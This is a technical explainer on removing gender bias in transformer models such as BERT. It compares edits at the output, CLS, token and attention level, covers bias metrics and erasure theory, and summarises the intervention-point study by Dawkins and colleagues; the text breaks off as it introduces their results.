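# Where in a Transformer to Remove Bias: Final Layers, Earlier Layers and Attention Heads

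## The places where bias can be removed, and how bias is measured

Language models learn grammar and facts from very large amounts of human text, but they also absorb its associations, including some about social groups. For example, a model may associate doctors with men, nurses with women, and certain religions with violence. Researchers say a model has social bias when it represents or handles text about different groups in systematically different ways that the task does not justify.

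Some methods reduce bias by editing the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes between input and prediction, leaving the training text unchanged. The usual edit is a projection, which subtracts a vector's component along a direction that encodes gender or race. A modern model computes many vectors at each layer, so anyone editing them has to choose where to do it. The intervention point is the place where someone changes a vector or weight, and it affects how much bias remains and how much accuracy the model loses. Most experiments on this choice concern gender bias in English and treat gender as binary. Much of the early work used BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018.

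### One sentence pair on its way through BERT

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, illustrate the problem with the premise "The doctor prepared a pie" and the hypothesis "The woman prepared a pie". The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the answer is "neutral". The correct answer here is "neutral", since the doctor may or may not be a woman. A model that associates doctors with men may answer "contradiction".

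*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) takes both sentences as one sequence. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts a special classification token at the front and adds a separator after each sentence. The pie pair comes to fifteen tokens, including full stops. Each token starts out as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of learned vectors for the token, its position and the sentence it belongs to. Context has no effect at this stage, so the token vector for "doctor" is the same in every text.

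Twelve layers follow in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions. Each layer contains twelve attention heads that run in parallel. From every token's vector, a head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query q of token i with the key k of every token j, and uses the resulting weights to average the values v:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √64)

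output(i) = sum over j of weight(i, j) × v_j

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Queries and keys determine how much "woman" draws on "doctor", and values are the information passed from "doctor" to "woman". The layer combines the outputs of its twelve attention heads and adds the result to the token's vector. Then it runs the vector through a small feed-forward network and adds that result too. This running vector, to which every layer adds its output, is called the residual stream. Its state after a given layer is the token representation at that layer.

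The CLS vector is the vector of the classification token, which does not represent a word. It collects information from the other tokens through attention. After layer 12, the pooler multiplies the CLS vector by a matrix and maps each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the output representation, which a linear classifier converts into probabilities for the three answers.

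An experimenter can step in almost anywhere along this path. The main intervention points, from the input to the output, are these:

| Intervention point | What the edit changes | What the model still computes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Every token's starting vector | All twelve layers, pooler, classifier |
| Queries, keys and values in a layer | Three vectors per token in each of twelve heads | That layer's mixing of tokens, and everything later |
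| Token representations after a layer | Every token's vector, CLS included | The remaining layers, pooler, classifier |
| CLS vector after layer 12 | One vector | Pooler, classifier |
| Output representation | One vector | Classifier |

Only the CLS vector is used after layer 12, so editing the vector for "doctor" at that point doesn't change the prediction. Dawkins and colleagues therefore edit token representations at layer 11, the last layer where such edits can affect the prediction. An edit there affects it only through one more round of attention. Earlier edits can influence more of the computation, but they also leave the model more layers to reconstruct gender from other words.

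Most of today's large language models are decoders, in which a token can draw only on itself and the tokens to its left. The vector for "doctor" therefore cannot depend on "woman" if "woman" comes later in the text. The model uses the last token's vector to assign a probability to each possible next token, so experimenters often edit the residual stream at that position or the heads that add to it. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a bias direction from the outputs of selected heads at the last token. The bias it targets is a preference for answers in a certain place in a list, rather than a social bias. Adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs, without changing its weights, is called steering. Ablation is a cruder method that switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero.

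### Measures of intrinsic bias

Researchers measure bias at two stages. Intrinsic bias is bias in the pre-trained model, before anyone trains it on a particular task. Downstream bias, which many papers call extrinsic bias, is bias in a model's predictions on a particular task.

The oldest intrinsic measure still in wide use for whole sentences is the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, built it by slotting words into nearly empty templates such as "This is Katie." To test whether a model links men with careers and women with family, they compare the vectors of sentences that contain men's names (set X) and women's names (set Y) with those of sentences about careers (A) and family (B). For each name sentence w,

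s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w to A − mean cosine similarity of w to B

The effect size is the mean of s over X minus the mean of s over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over both sets. An effect size of zero means no measured difference between X and Y.

SEAT scores are hard to interpret and to compare across papers. On the career test, May and colleagues found an effect of only 0.08 in the large version of BERT, though they warn that the test can detect bias but not show its absence. Their results were also inconsistent. Tests of whether BERT links men with mathematics over art and with science over art should give similar results, yet the first association was highly significant and the second was not. For BERT-base, *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.48 on the career test, while *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*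 (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) reports 1.04 on nominally the same test. Papers also take the sentence vector from different places. May and colleagues use the CLS vector, and *MABEL* (2022), a paper on reducing gender bias, uses the pooler output. This matters when comparing intervention points, because a score computed from a vector taken before the pooler is unaffected by edits made after it.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) measures bias from the model's predictions instead of its geometry. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote its 16,995 test items, which cover gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. One begins "My mother came into the house." In the stereotypical next sentence she cooks and cleans, in the anti-stereotypical one she drinks beer and plays pool, and the unrelated one is about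 a sock. The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The ideal score is 50, and BERT-base scored 58.3.

A model that chose at random would also score 50, so the stereotype score means little without a check that the model still works. The language modelling score, which is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful continuation above the unrelated one, provides that check. BERT-base scored 85.4. RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, had a nearly perfect stereotype score of 50.5, but its language modelling score was only 68.2. An edit that damages a model can produce the same pattern and be mistaken for successful bias removal.

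Counting items also ignores how far apart the probabilities are. For the sentence about the mother, BERT gave the stereotype a probability of 0.99998 and the anti-stereotype 0.99995, and StereoSet counts that as a full instance of bias. Dawkins and colleagues therefore revised the measures to account for the size of the difference and to compare each item with a gender-swapped copy. StereoSet remains a common starting point, though as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out, it does not locate bias inside a model.

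### Measures of downstream bias

The pie sentences belong to the occupation-gender inference test, a downstream measure. In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) used a template to generate over two million sentence pairs, with an occupation in the premise and a gendered word in the hypothesis. The right answer is always "neutral". In one example, with the premise "The driver owns a cabinet", an inference model built on word embeddings leaned towards entailment when the subject of the hypothesis was "man" and towards contradiction when it was "woman".

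The simplest score is the fraction of pairs that the model labels neutral. BERT scored 39.7%, although it got about 90% right on an ordinary inference benchmark, so its failures here are not due to poor inference in general. Dawkins and colleagues multiply this fraction by the share of cases in which the answer stays the same when the gender changes. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would score perfectly on both fractions, so a result on this test is meaningful only alongside the model's accuracy on ordinary inference questions.

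The other common downstream measure is the gap in true positive rates. A classifier's true positive rate for female surgeons is the share of them it correctly labels as surgeons, and the gap is the difference between that rate and the rate for male surgeons. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict the occupation. A simple classifier based on which words occur recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so recruiting with it would make the existing imbalance worse.

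Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies narrowed these gaps but did not close them. A classifier could still guess the subject's gender correctly 68% of the time in a balanced sample, where chance is 50%, because too many other words indicate gender. This is one reason to edit a model's vectors rather than its input text.

Intrinsic scores need no task-specific training, but they do not reliably predict downstream ones. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased, trained hundreds of systems on them and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with both metrics built from the same words. It found a moderate to high correlation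 for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), but little or none for hate speech detection. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation from earlier work disappeared when the intrinsic and downstream measurements used different datasets.

Intrinsic and downstream measures of bias can agree when they test the same association on similar text, but it seems unwise to count on agreement otherwise. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still lists as a known problem that intrinsic scores can change while downstream behaviour does not. The best place to intervene according to StereoSet may therefore be a poor one for a classifier that sorts job applicants.

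### How the question of place arose

Projection is older than BERT. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. They found that one direction captures much of the gender information. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", and also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". If g is a vector of length one along that direction, projection replaces a word's vector w with

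w − ⟨w, g⟩ g

where the inner product ⟨w, g⟩ measures how far w points along g. This is a hard projection; a soft one subtracts only a fraction of the component. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to change neutral words such as "nurse" and to spare words such as "brother", which are gendered by definition.

Liang and colleagues extended the method to sentence representations. There is no fixed list of sentence vectors to correct, so they took natural sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and film reviews, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and estimated the gender directions from the resulting vectors. Nobody can list all the neutral sentences, so they removed these directions from every sentence vector. As a result, a sentence like "she gave birth to me" also lost gender information. In BERT, the average absolute SEAT effect size fell from 0.354 to 0.256, but on one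 of the six tests it rose from 0.108 to 0.437 and changed sign. Accuracy on film-review sentiment fell from 92.7% to 89.1%.

Word embeddings could be edited only in the table of word vectors, but deep models can be edited in many places. According to Kaneko and Bollegala, choosing among them is hard because the large version of BERT has 24 layers and 340 million parameters, it is not obvious which of them produce the bias attached to a word, and the same word can show bias in one context and none in another. Liang and colleagues edited the model's output, after Dev and colleagues had already tried editing near the input, first in ELMo, an earlier model with three layers. Projecting gender out of all three layers raised the share of neutral answers on Dev and colleagues' inference test only from 39.1% to 41.9%, about as much as projecting out random directions. Projecting it out of the first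 layer alone, where vectors do not yet depend on context, raised the share to 50.2%.

In BERT they edited only the input embeddings, and the timing of the edit also affected the results. The share of neutral answers fell from 39.7% to 37.1% when they applied the projection only after fine-tuning (the further training that fits a model to a task). It rose to 52.6% when they also kept the projection in place during fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inference questions.

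## What theory says an edit at one point can do

Dev and colleagues reduced bias more by applying a projection to ELMo's first layer alone than by applying it to all three layers. To see why removing more gender information might not always reduce bias further, it helps to work out what a projection removes from a vector and what the rest of the model can still compute from the remainder.

### What a projection removes

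At a given intervention point, let d be the mean vector of inputs about men minus the mean vector of inputs about women. A projection replaces each vector x with

x′ = x − α × (x · d / d · d) × d

where α is 1 for a hard projection and smaller for a soft one. Researchers have estimated gender directions in several ways, but the difference in means has a special property. As Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE*, linear erasure succeeds exactly when all groups have the same mean vector.

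A linear classifier that tries to predict gender from x computes a score b + w · x, and training chooses b and w to minimise a convex loss, such as the logistic loss. If men and women have the same mean vector, the classifier can do no better than ignoring x by setting w = 0. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). Because the score is linear, the group's average score is the score of its mean vector. Groups with equal means therefore have the same average score, and the classifier can do no better than giving every input that score, which it can do with w = 0. When the means differ, moving w slightly from 0 towards the difference lowers the logistic loss. A hard projection along d makes the means equal, so removing one direction is enough for an attribute with two values.

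Many other edits also make the means equal, since any matrix that sends d to zero will do. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least, as measured by mean squared distance:

x′ = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens them, rescaling and decorrelating them so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE then subtracts the result from x.

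For an attribute with two values, LEACE subtracts a multiple of d from x, as an orthogonal projection does, but the size of the multiple differs. The orthogonal projection subtracts all of x's component along d. LEACE in effect predicts gender from the full vector by linear regression and subtracts d in proportion to the prediction, so it can keep any part of the component along d that is unrelated to gender.

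Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with a vector of two numbers. The first number, a, is +1 or −1 at random. The attribute z is also +1 or −1, independently of a, and the second number is a + z. The groups z = +1 and z = −1 differ on average only in the second number, so an orthogonal projection sets that number to zero, which moves the vector a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE subtracts only z, which leaves (a, a) and moves the vector a mean squared distance of 1.

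The benefit of a smaller edit depends on whether the weights after it are retrained. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that if a new linear classifier is trained on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. Choosing LEACE over an orthogonal projection may therefore make no difference at the output representation when the classifier is newly trained. In the middle of a language model, the later layers usually keep their old weights, so the extra disturbance from an orthogonal projection can do harm.

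Even the smallest possible edit can distort other information if a useful feature points in nearly the same direction as gender. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied linear maps that delete one direction and keep another intact. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, such a map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99, and no such map exists when ρ is 1 or −1. In small artificial networks where two features shared an axis, LEACE made one undetectable and more than doubled the error on the other.

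### Why a late edit can fail

A constructed example, based on the pie sentences, shows how a projection can satisfy the theorem and still leave a biased verdict. Let g be +1 if the hypothesis is about a man and −1 if it is about a woman. Let s be 1 if the premise is about a doctor and −1 if it is about a nurse. Suppose that some layer computes a contradiction feature

c = ReLU(s − g − 1)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The feature is 1 for a doctor and a woman, and 0 for the other three combinations. The final vector is (g, s, c), and a fixed classifier answers "contradiction" whenever c exceeds 0.5. All four combinations are equally common.

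The mean final vector is (1, 0, 0) for men and (−1, 0, 0.5) for women, so d = (2, 0, −0.5) and d · d = 4.25. For the doctor and the woman, x · d is −2.5, so the projection subtracts −0.59 times d, turning (−1, 1, 1) into (0.18, 1, 0.71). For the doctor and the man, it subtracts 0.47 times d, turning (1, 1, 0) into (0.06, 1, 0.24). The woman's c, now 0.71, is still above the threshold, and the man's, now 0.24, is still below it.

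| Input | Final vector (g, s, c) | c after projecting at the end | c after LEACE at the end | c after removing g before the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, man | (1, 1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Doctor, woman | (−1, 1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Nurse, man | (1, −1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Nurse, woman | (−1, −1, 0) | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0 |

Both late edits have the effect the theorem guarantees. After the projection, c averages 0.24 for both men and women, but only because a gap among the nurses now offsets the gap among the doctors. The bias depended on the combination of gender and occupation, so an edit that equalises the overall means for men and women can't correct it within each occupation.

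Removing g before the layer works much better. With g set to 0, the feature becomes ReLU(s − 1), which is 0 for both doctors and nurses, so the verdict no longer depends on gender. But the model also misses contradictions it should find. If s = 1 stood for "father" instead of "doctor", c = 1 would be sensible for a woman, and the early edit would remove that too.

How well this applies to real models depends on how they use gender. Suppose the layer had computed c = −g/2, so that gender shifted the feature by the same amount for every occupation. Then d would be (2, 0, −1), and projecting it out at the end would make c exactly 0 for everyone. So a late edit is enough if gender has a constant, additive effect on the final vector, but not if earlier layers have combined gender with something else. Real models presumably do some of both. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's final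 CLS vectors for biographies, it more than halved the gap in true positive rates but did not close it.

A still later edit changes the classifier's weights and leaves the vector alone. Samanta and colleagues tried this in their artificial networks by training the output weights to suppress one feature. This avoided the damage LEACE had done to the other feature on the same axis. But the training only hid the suppressed feature. The networks' score for detecting it fell to 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and resetting a single number, the output's bias term, raised it to 0.815.

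### What the predicted labels can leak

People who use a classifier often see only its predicted labels, so a more modest goal is to keep those labels from leaking gender. Labels leak gender if someone can use them to guess it better than chance. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that whether linear erasure prevents this depends on the number of labels.

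With two labels, the edit keeps the predicted labels from revealing gender if the task classifier is linear with a threshold and no classifier of that type can predict gender from the edited vectors. Chaining two thresholded linear classifiers gives another one. So if the labels revealed gender, predicting the label from the vector and then gender from the label would amount to a thresholded linear classifier that predicts gender from the edited vectors, which contradicts the second assumption.

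Although the worked example has only two verdicts, "contradiction" still occurs only for women after the late projection. This is consistent with the theorem, because Ravfogel and colleagues assume a stronger condition than equal means. Equal means rule out any improvement in a convex loss, but a threshold can still beat chance. Here the threshold on c identifies the gender correctly in three cases out of four.

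Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect erasure. It applies when the data contain as many men as women and no linear classifier beats chance at predicting gender by more than ε. The differences between how often men and women receive each label, summed over both labels, are then at most 4ε. In the example, ε is 0.25 and the sum is 1, so the bias reaches the bound.

With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. After the projection, the four vectors in the example form a parallelogram, with the men at two opposite corners and the women at the other two. No straight line separates the men from the women, but a softmax classifier with four labels can give each corner its own label, and the label then determines the gender. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for any number of regions, as long as the boundaries between them are linear and everyone within a region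 has the same gender.

They also tested it on BERT's final CLS vectors for biographies, after a linear method had removed gender. When they trained a classifier specifically to leak gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked much less, so the test shows that near-complete leakage is possible but not that it is typical.

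Few of the tasks in this literature have only two labels. Natural language inference has three, the biographies have 28, and a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary. BERT also has a nonlinear pooler between the CLS vector and the classifier, so two groups can have the same mean before the pooler and different means after it. The theorem about equal means applies to the classifier itself only at the output representation, because no other intervention point in BERT feeds directly into a linear classifier.

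### Edits inside attention

Before the softmax, an attention head's score for tokens i and j is q_i · k_j / 8. Let u be a vector of length one that encodes gender in the head's 64-dimensional space. Every query and key splits into a component along u and a remainder, so

q_i · k_j = (q_i · u)(k_j · u) + (remainder of q_i) · (remainder of k_j)

A hard projection of the queries, the keys or both deletes the first product. All three edits therefore give identical attention scores, and any difference between them in an experiment would have to come from something else.

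Editing the queries, the keys or both can affect the attention score differently. If the experimenter estimates one direction for queries and another for keys, each edit removes a different product from the score. A soft projection also makes the edits differ. With α = 0.5, editing only the queries removes half of the product, while editing both removes three quarters. The edits differ under LEACE too, because its matrix is generally not symmetric, and only a symmetric matrix can be moved from the query to the key without changing the score.

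Deleting the product changes the attention weights only if the keys have different components along u, because softmax gives the same weights when every score rises by the same amount. Suppose the query for "doctor" has a component of 2 along u, the key for "woman" has 4 and the key for "pie" has 0. The product adds 2 × 4 / 8 = 1 to the score for "woman" and nothing to the score for "pie". That multiplies the weight of "woman" relative to "pie" by e, or about 2.7, and the projection removes this factor.

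Editing queries or keys changes how much one token draws on another, but not the information that passes between them. Editing values changes that information without changing the attention weights. Because the head's output is a weighted sum of values, removing the component along u from each value gives the same result as removing it from the sum, so the output has no component along u.

None of these edits acts directly on the residual stream, so gender information already in a token's vector still reaches the feed-forward network. In the worked example, if the CLS vector already contains both g and s, editing the next layer's queries, keys or values will not stop that layer's feed-forward network from computing c. If g is still only in the vector for "woman", it has to pass through attention first, and projecting the values could stop it. The edit would have to cover every head that carries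 gender, in every layer where the transfer can happen. Projecting the token representations before the layer is a broader edit, because the layer computes its queries, keys and values from them and adds its output to them.

The same reasoning explains why the vectors of ordinary tokens stop mattering at the end of BERT. The CLS vector after layer 12 depends on all the tokens after layer 11:

CLS after layer 12 = F(CLS after layer 11, sum over j of weight(CLS, j) × v_j)

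where F stands for the rest of the layer. No later step mixes tokens, so an edit to the vector for "doctor" after layer 12 comes too late. Within layer 12, the keys and values of every token still count, but the only query that counts is that of the CLS token, since the others only affect vectors that the pooler ignores. This holds for predictions made from CLS. A classifier that averages the vectors of all tokens, as some do, responds to an edit of any of them.

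### How later layers can rebuild gender

So far the argument favours early edits, but they carry a risk of their own. Linear erasure at one layer does not stop the next layer from making gender linearly available again. Suppose that a vector contains two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1, and that gender is their product. Men have a = b and women have a = −b. Both numbers average zero in both groups, so the means are already equal and LEACE has nothing to remove. Yet a feed-forward network with two units can compute

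ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

which is +1 for every man and −1 for every woman. One layer after a formally perfect linear erasure, gender is a direction again. For this reason Belrose and colleagues, when they erase at every layer, fit each edit to vectors that the previous edits have already changed.

BERT rebuilds some properties in this way. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about parts of speech from one layer at a time by repeatedly training a linear classifier and projecting out the direction it used. They then trained classifiers to recover the information from the layers that followed. The accuracy of these later classifiers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points when the edit was to one of the first seven layers, but by 17 to 46 points when it was to a layer in the second half of the network.

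The pattern reversed when they masked the word, so that BERT had to infer its part of speech from the context. Removing the information at the second layer then left later layers with only 33% to 42% accuracy. Rebuilding seems to depend on how much other evidence the model has. Gender may therefore be easy to rebuild, since texts about people often contain many clues to it, as the biographies without names and pronouns showed. This is only a guess, because the experiment tested grammar rather than gender.

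Ablation experiments on attention had similar results. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model, and another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same for single heads in several families of models. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of it came from layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, so removing one contribution to a vector changes the scale of the rest.

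It is less clear whether later components respond to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they do not. On their account, some components always oppose a certain signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal weakens their opposition. A formula with a fixed slope described 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined in four models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that the compensation depends on which heads an experimenter removes. Removing one particular set of three heads exposed their backups almost perfectly (0.94, where 0.5 is chance), while removing other sets of three that did similar damage did not (0.40). The two findings are compatible if each backup opposes one particular signal.

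Both accounts imply that if a later component already offsets part of the gender signal, removing the signal also removes the offset, so the prediction changes less than the size of the edit would suggest. These studies do not test gender, so they do not estimate how much of a bias edit would be undone.

A model that generates text can also recover from an edit because it takes its own output as input. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics at a middle layer. In 3.8% of its answers, the model broke off, started again and did better, although the steering continued. The model also corrected itself without steering when its answer began with off-topic text, so much of this recovery was a reaction to the text and not to the altered vectors. These corrections are not evidence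 that later layers rebuild a removed concept.

### What complete erasure would cost

Later layers can recover gender only because linear erasure leaves some information about it behind. If the edited vectors contained no information about gender in any form, nothing computed from them alone could contain any either, by the data-processing inequality from information theory. Complete erasure at an early layer would therefore persist through to the prediction.

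However, the edit would have to treat all tokens together. In the example with a and b, suppose a is in one token's vector and b is in another's. Gender can't be predicted at all from either vector alone, but attention can combine them.

Complete erasure also limits what else can survive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the bound

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

for original vectors X, attribute A and erased vectors Z. The left side is the information that the erased vectors retain about the originals. The right side is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains for someone who knows the attribute. The proof assumes a finite number of possible vectors and no overlap between the groups.

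The worked example meets these assumptions. Its four equally likely inputs carry 2 bits of information, 1 of which is gender, so complete erasure can keep at most 1 bit. Removing g before the layer keeps exactly 1 bit, the difference between doctor and nurse. The late linear projection leaves four distinct vectors, so it keeps both bits. A companion bound implies that at least 1 bit of gender information then remains, which is all of it. The projection only prevents linear classifiers trained on a convex loss from detecting gender.

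The bound is favorable in this example because gender and occupation are independent, which they are not in real data. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) show that if a vector combines an attribute with other content that is independent of it, an ideal eraser can remove the attribute and keep all of the other content. They note that no method can fully do both if the content gives clues to the attribute. Being a nurse, for example, is a clue to gender. In a simulation, small departures from independence did only slight damage.

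Methods that aim at complete erasure have improved quickly. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical edit could defeat nonlinear classifiers in general without destroying useful information, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested five earlier erasure methods on BERT. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance after the best of these methods. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about chance.

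On the biographies, the loss of accuracy was clear in BERT but mild in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, provided that the method could use the profession labels during erasure. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss may reflect how a particular model entangles gender with profession more than any unavoidable link between them. Simai and colleagues report an even better balance between erasure and accuracy on BERT without using profession labels, though their guarantee holds for an ideal solution that training may not reach.

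These nonlinear methods are easiest to use at the end of a model. Obliviator turns each vector into a new set of features. A new classifier can be trained on those features, but a frozen middle layer was trained on vectors in the original format. Simai and colleagues' method has a decoder that turns the erased features back into ordinary vectors for any chosen value of the attribute. Later layers could in principle use these vectors, and if the erasure were perfect, decoding every input with the same value would keep them from revealing gender.

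## Four intervention points compared in BERT

In theory, a projection at the very end of a model can leave bias in place, and later layers may undo a projection applied earlier. Dawkins and colleagues ran the only study that compares the output representation, the CLS vector, the other tokens' vectors and the attention mechanism in the same model. They built 74 edited versions of BERT-base and tested each for intrinsic bias, downstream bias and accuracy.

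### How the edits work

The four intervention points, from the output inwards, are the output representation, the CLS vector after layer 12, all token representations after layer 11, and the queries, keys and values inside layer 11. Each intervention includes the edits closer to the output, so a model with edited tokens after layer 11 also has an edited CLS vector and output representation, and a model with edited attention has all four edits.

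To find the gender directions at each point, Dawkins and colleagues fed BERT a small set of sentence pairs that differed only in gender. They recorded the two vectors for each pair at that point, took the difference, and ran a principal component analysis on the differences. This finds the direction g₁ that accounts for the largest share of their variance, then a second direction g₂ at right angles to it, and so on. The edited vector is

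h′ = h − sum over i of a_i ⟨h, g_i⟩ g_i

where the sum covers one or two directions. In a hard projection every a_i is 1. In a soft projection a_i is the share of the variance that direction i explains, which Dawkins and colleagues call information weighting. If g₁ explained 60% of the variance, for instance, a soft projection would remove 60% of the vector's component along g₁ and leave the rest. The idea is to remove less along directions that are less certain to represent gender. Neither kind of projection changes any of BERT's weights. The direction g₁ may also differ from the difference between the mean vectors of men and women, so the theorem that guarantees linear erasure does not strictly apply.

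Information weighting comes from earlier work on word embeddings. Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, studied models that treat "person" as if it meant "man". Given the premise "A person prepared a meal", one model assigned a probability of 0.93 to entailment when the hypothesis was "He prepared a meal", but only 0.24 when it was "She prepared a meal". Dawkins took the word vectors that had done best on a test of this bias and applied a soft projection along four gender directions. This reduced the error from 0.149 to 0.111, while a hard projection along the same directions gave an error of 0.150. None of the 23 other ways to assign the four weights to the four directions gave a lower error than the original. This is decent evidence for weighting, though it comes from a much simpler model and concerns a different bias.

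Dawkins and colleagues made 74 edited versions of BERT. At the output, they chose only between a hard and a soft projection, which gives 2 models. At layers 12 and 11, they also chose between one direction and two, which gives four options per layer. Combined with the options at later points, these make 8 models whose edits start at layer 12 and 32 whose edits start at layer 11. The attention edit has only one form, a hard projection along one direction. The queries, keys and values in each of the twelve heads have their own directions, 36 in all. Adding the attention edit to each of the 32 layer-11 models gives the remaining 32.

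### How they measured bias

During pre-training, BERT learned to judge whether one sentence follows another in a text. Part of StereoSet relies on this ability, as in the item about the mother who came into the house. Dawkins and colleagues read all 242 gender items of this kind in StereoSet's development set and discarded those that tested something other than gender. One discarded item, about a grandfather who needs help sending an email, was about age. They also corrected spelling and grammar.

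Their main objection to StereoSet's score was that it lacks a control. BERT may find a sentence unlikely because it is long, oddly worded or about something unusual. They therefore paired each item with a gender-swapped copy, in which the stereotype and the anti-stereotype trade places. For each pair,

s = p(stereotype) − p(anti-stereotype) + p′(stereotype) − p′(anti-stereotype)

where p is the probability that the sentence comes next in the original item and p′ is the same for the swapped copy. If BERT simply finds one of the sentences odd, whoever it is about, the terms cancel and s is zero.

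One item begins with a mother in a polka dot dress. BERT gave a probability of 0.999 to her liking to bake all day, and 0.025 to her wanting to go back to school for another degree. For a father in polka dot pants, it gave 0.993 to the baking and 0.989 to the degree. The value of s is 0.969, nearly all of it due to the low probability BERT gave to the mother wanting another degree.

Dawkins and colleagues measure stereotyping with Strength, the average of s over the 10% of pairs with the most bias. They leave out the other pairs because those have values near zero and would pull the average toward zero. They found that a different cut-off did not change the models' ranking. Still, there are at most 242 pairs, so Strength is an average over about 24 or fewer, and small differences in it mean little.

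A second measure, Distance, uses the unrelated sentences. BERT should reject these whatever the gender, but it often rejects them for only one gender. For example, it gave "Tomorrow is supposed to be cooler than today" a probability of 0.015 after a sentence about gentlemen gathering for a men's retreat, and 0.999 after the same sentence about ladies at a women's retreat. Distance averages this gap over the 10% of pairs where it is largest, and it measures uneven competence more than stereotyping.

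For downstream bias, they used 10,824 sentence pairs from Dev and colleagues' occupation-gender inference test, covering 164 occupations. Their fairness score is

fairness = accuracy × parity

where accuracy is the share of "neutral" answers and parity is the share of answers that do not depend on gender. The published parity values are all multiples of 1/164, so parity appears to be a count of occupations. The unedited model reached parity on 16 of them, or 9.8%, and labelled 38% of the pairs neutral, for a fairness score of 0.04.

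Neither parity nor accuracy would be enough alone. With hard projections along two directions at layer 12 and again at the output, parity rose to 0.88 while accuracy fell to 0.11. That model treated men and women alike by giving both the same wrong answer, so its fairness score of 0.10 seems about right. It still answered 82% of ordinary inference questions correctly, and about a third of those questions are neutral, so it can't have stopped answering "neutral" altogether.

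A model can score well on fairness by answering "neutral" too often, so Dawkins and colleagues also tested each edited model on the Stanford inference benchmark, SNLI, where the unedited model scored 88.9%. They called an edited model viable if it lost no more than 5%. This limit is necessary because the model with the highest fairness score, 0.92, had an SNLI accuracy of only 69.7%.

### The published comparison

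The published summary gives the best result at each intervention point. The figures in different columns may come from different settings, except that the SNLI figure and the fairness score next to it come from the same model.

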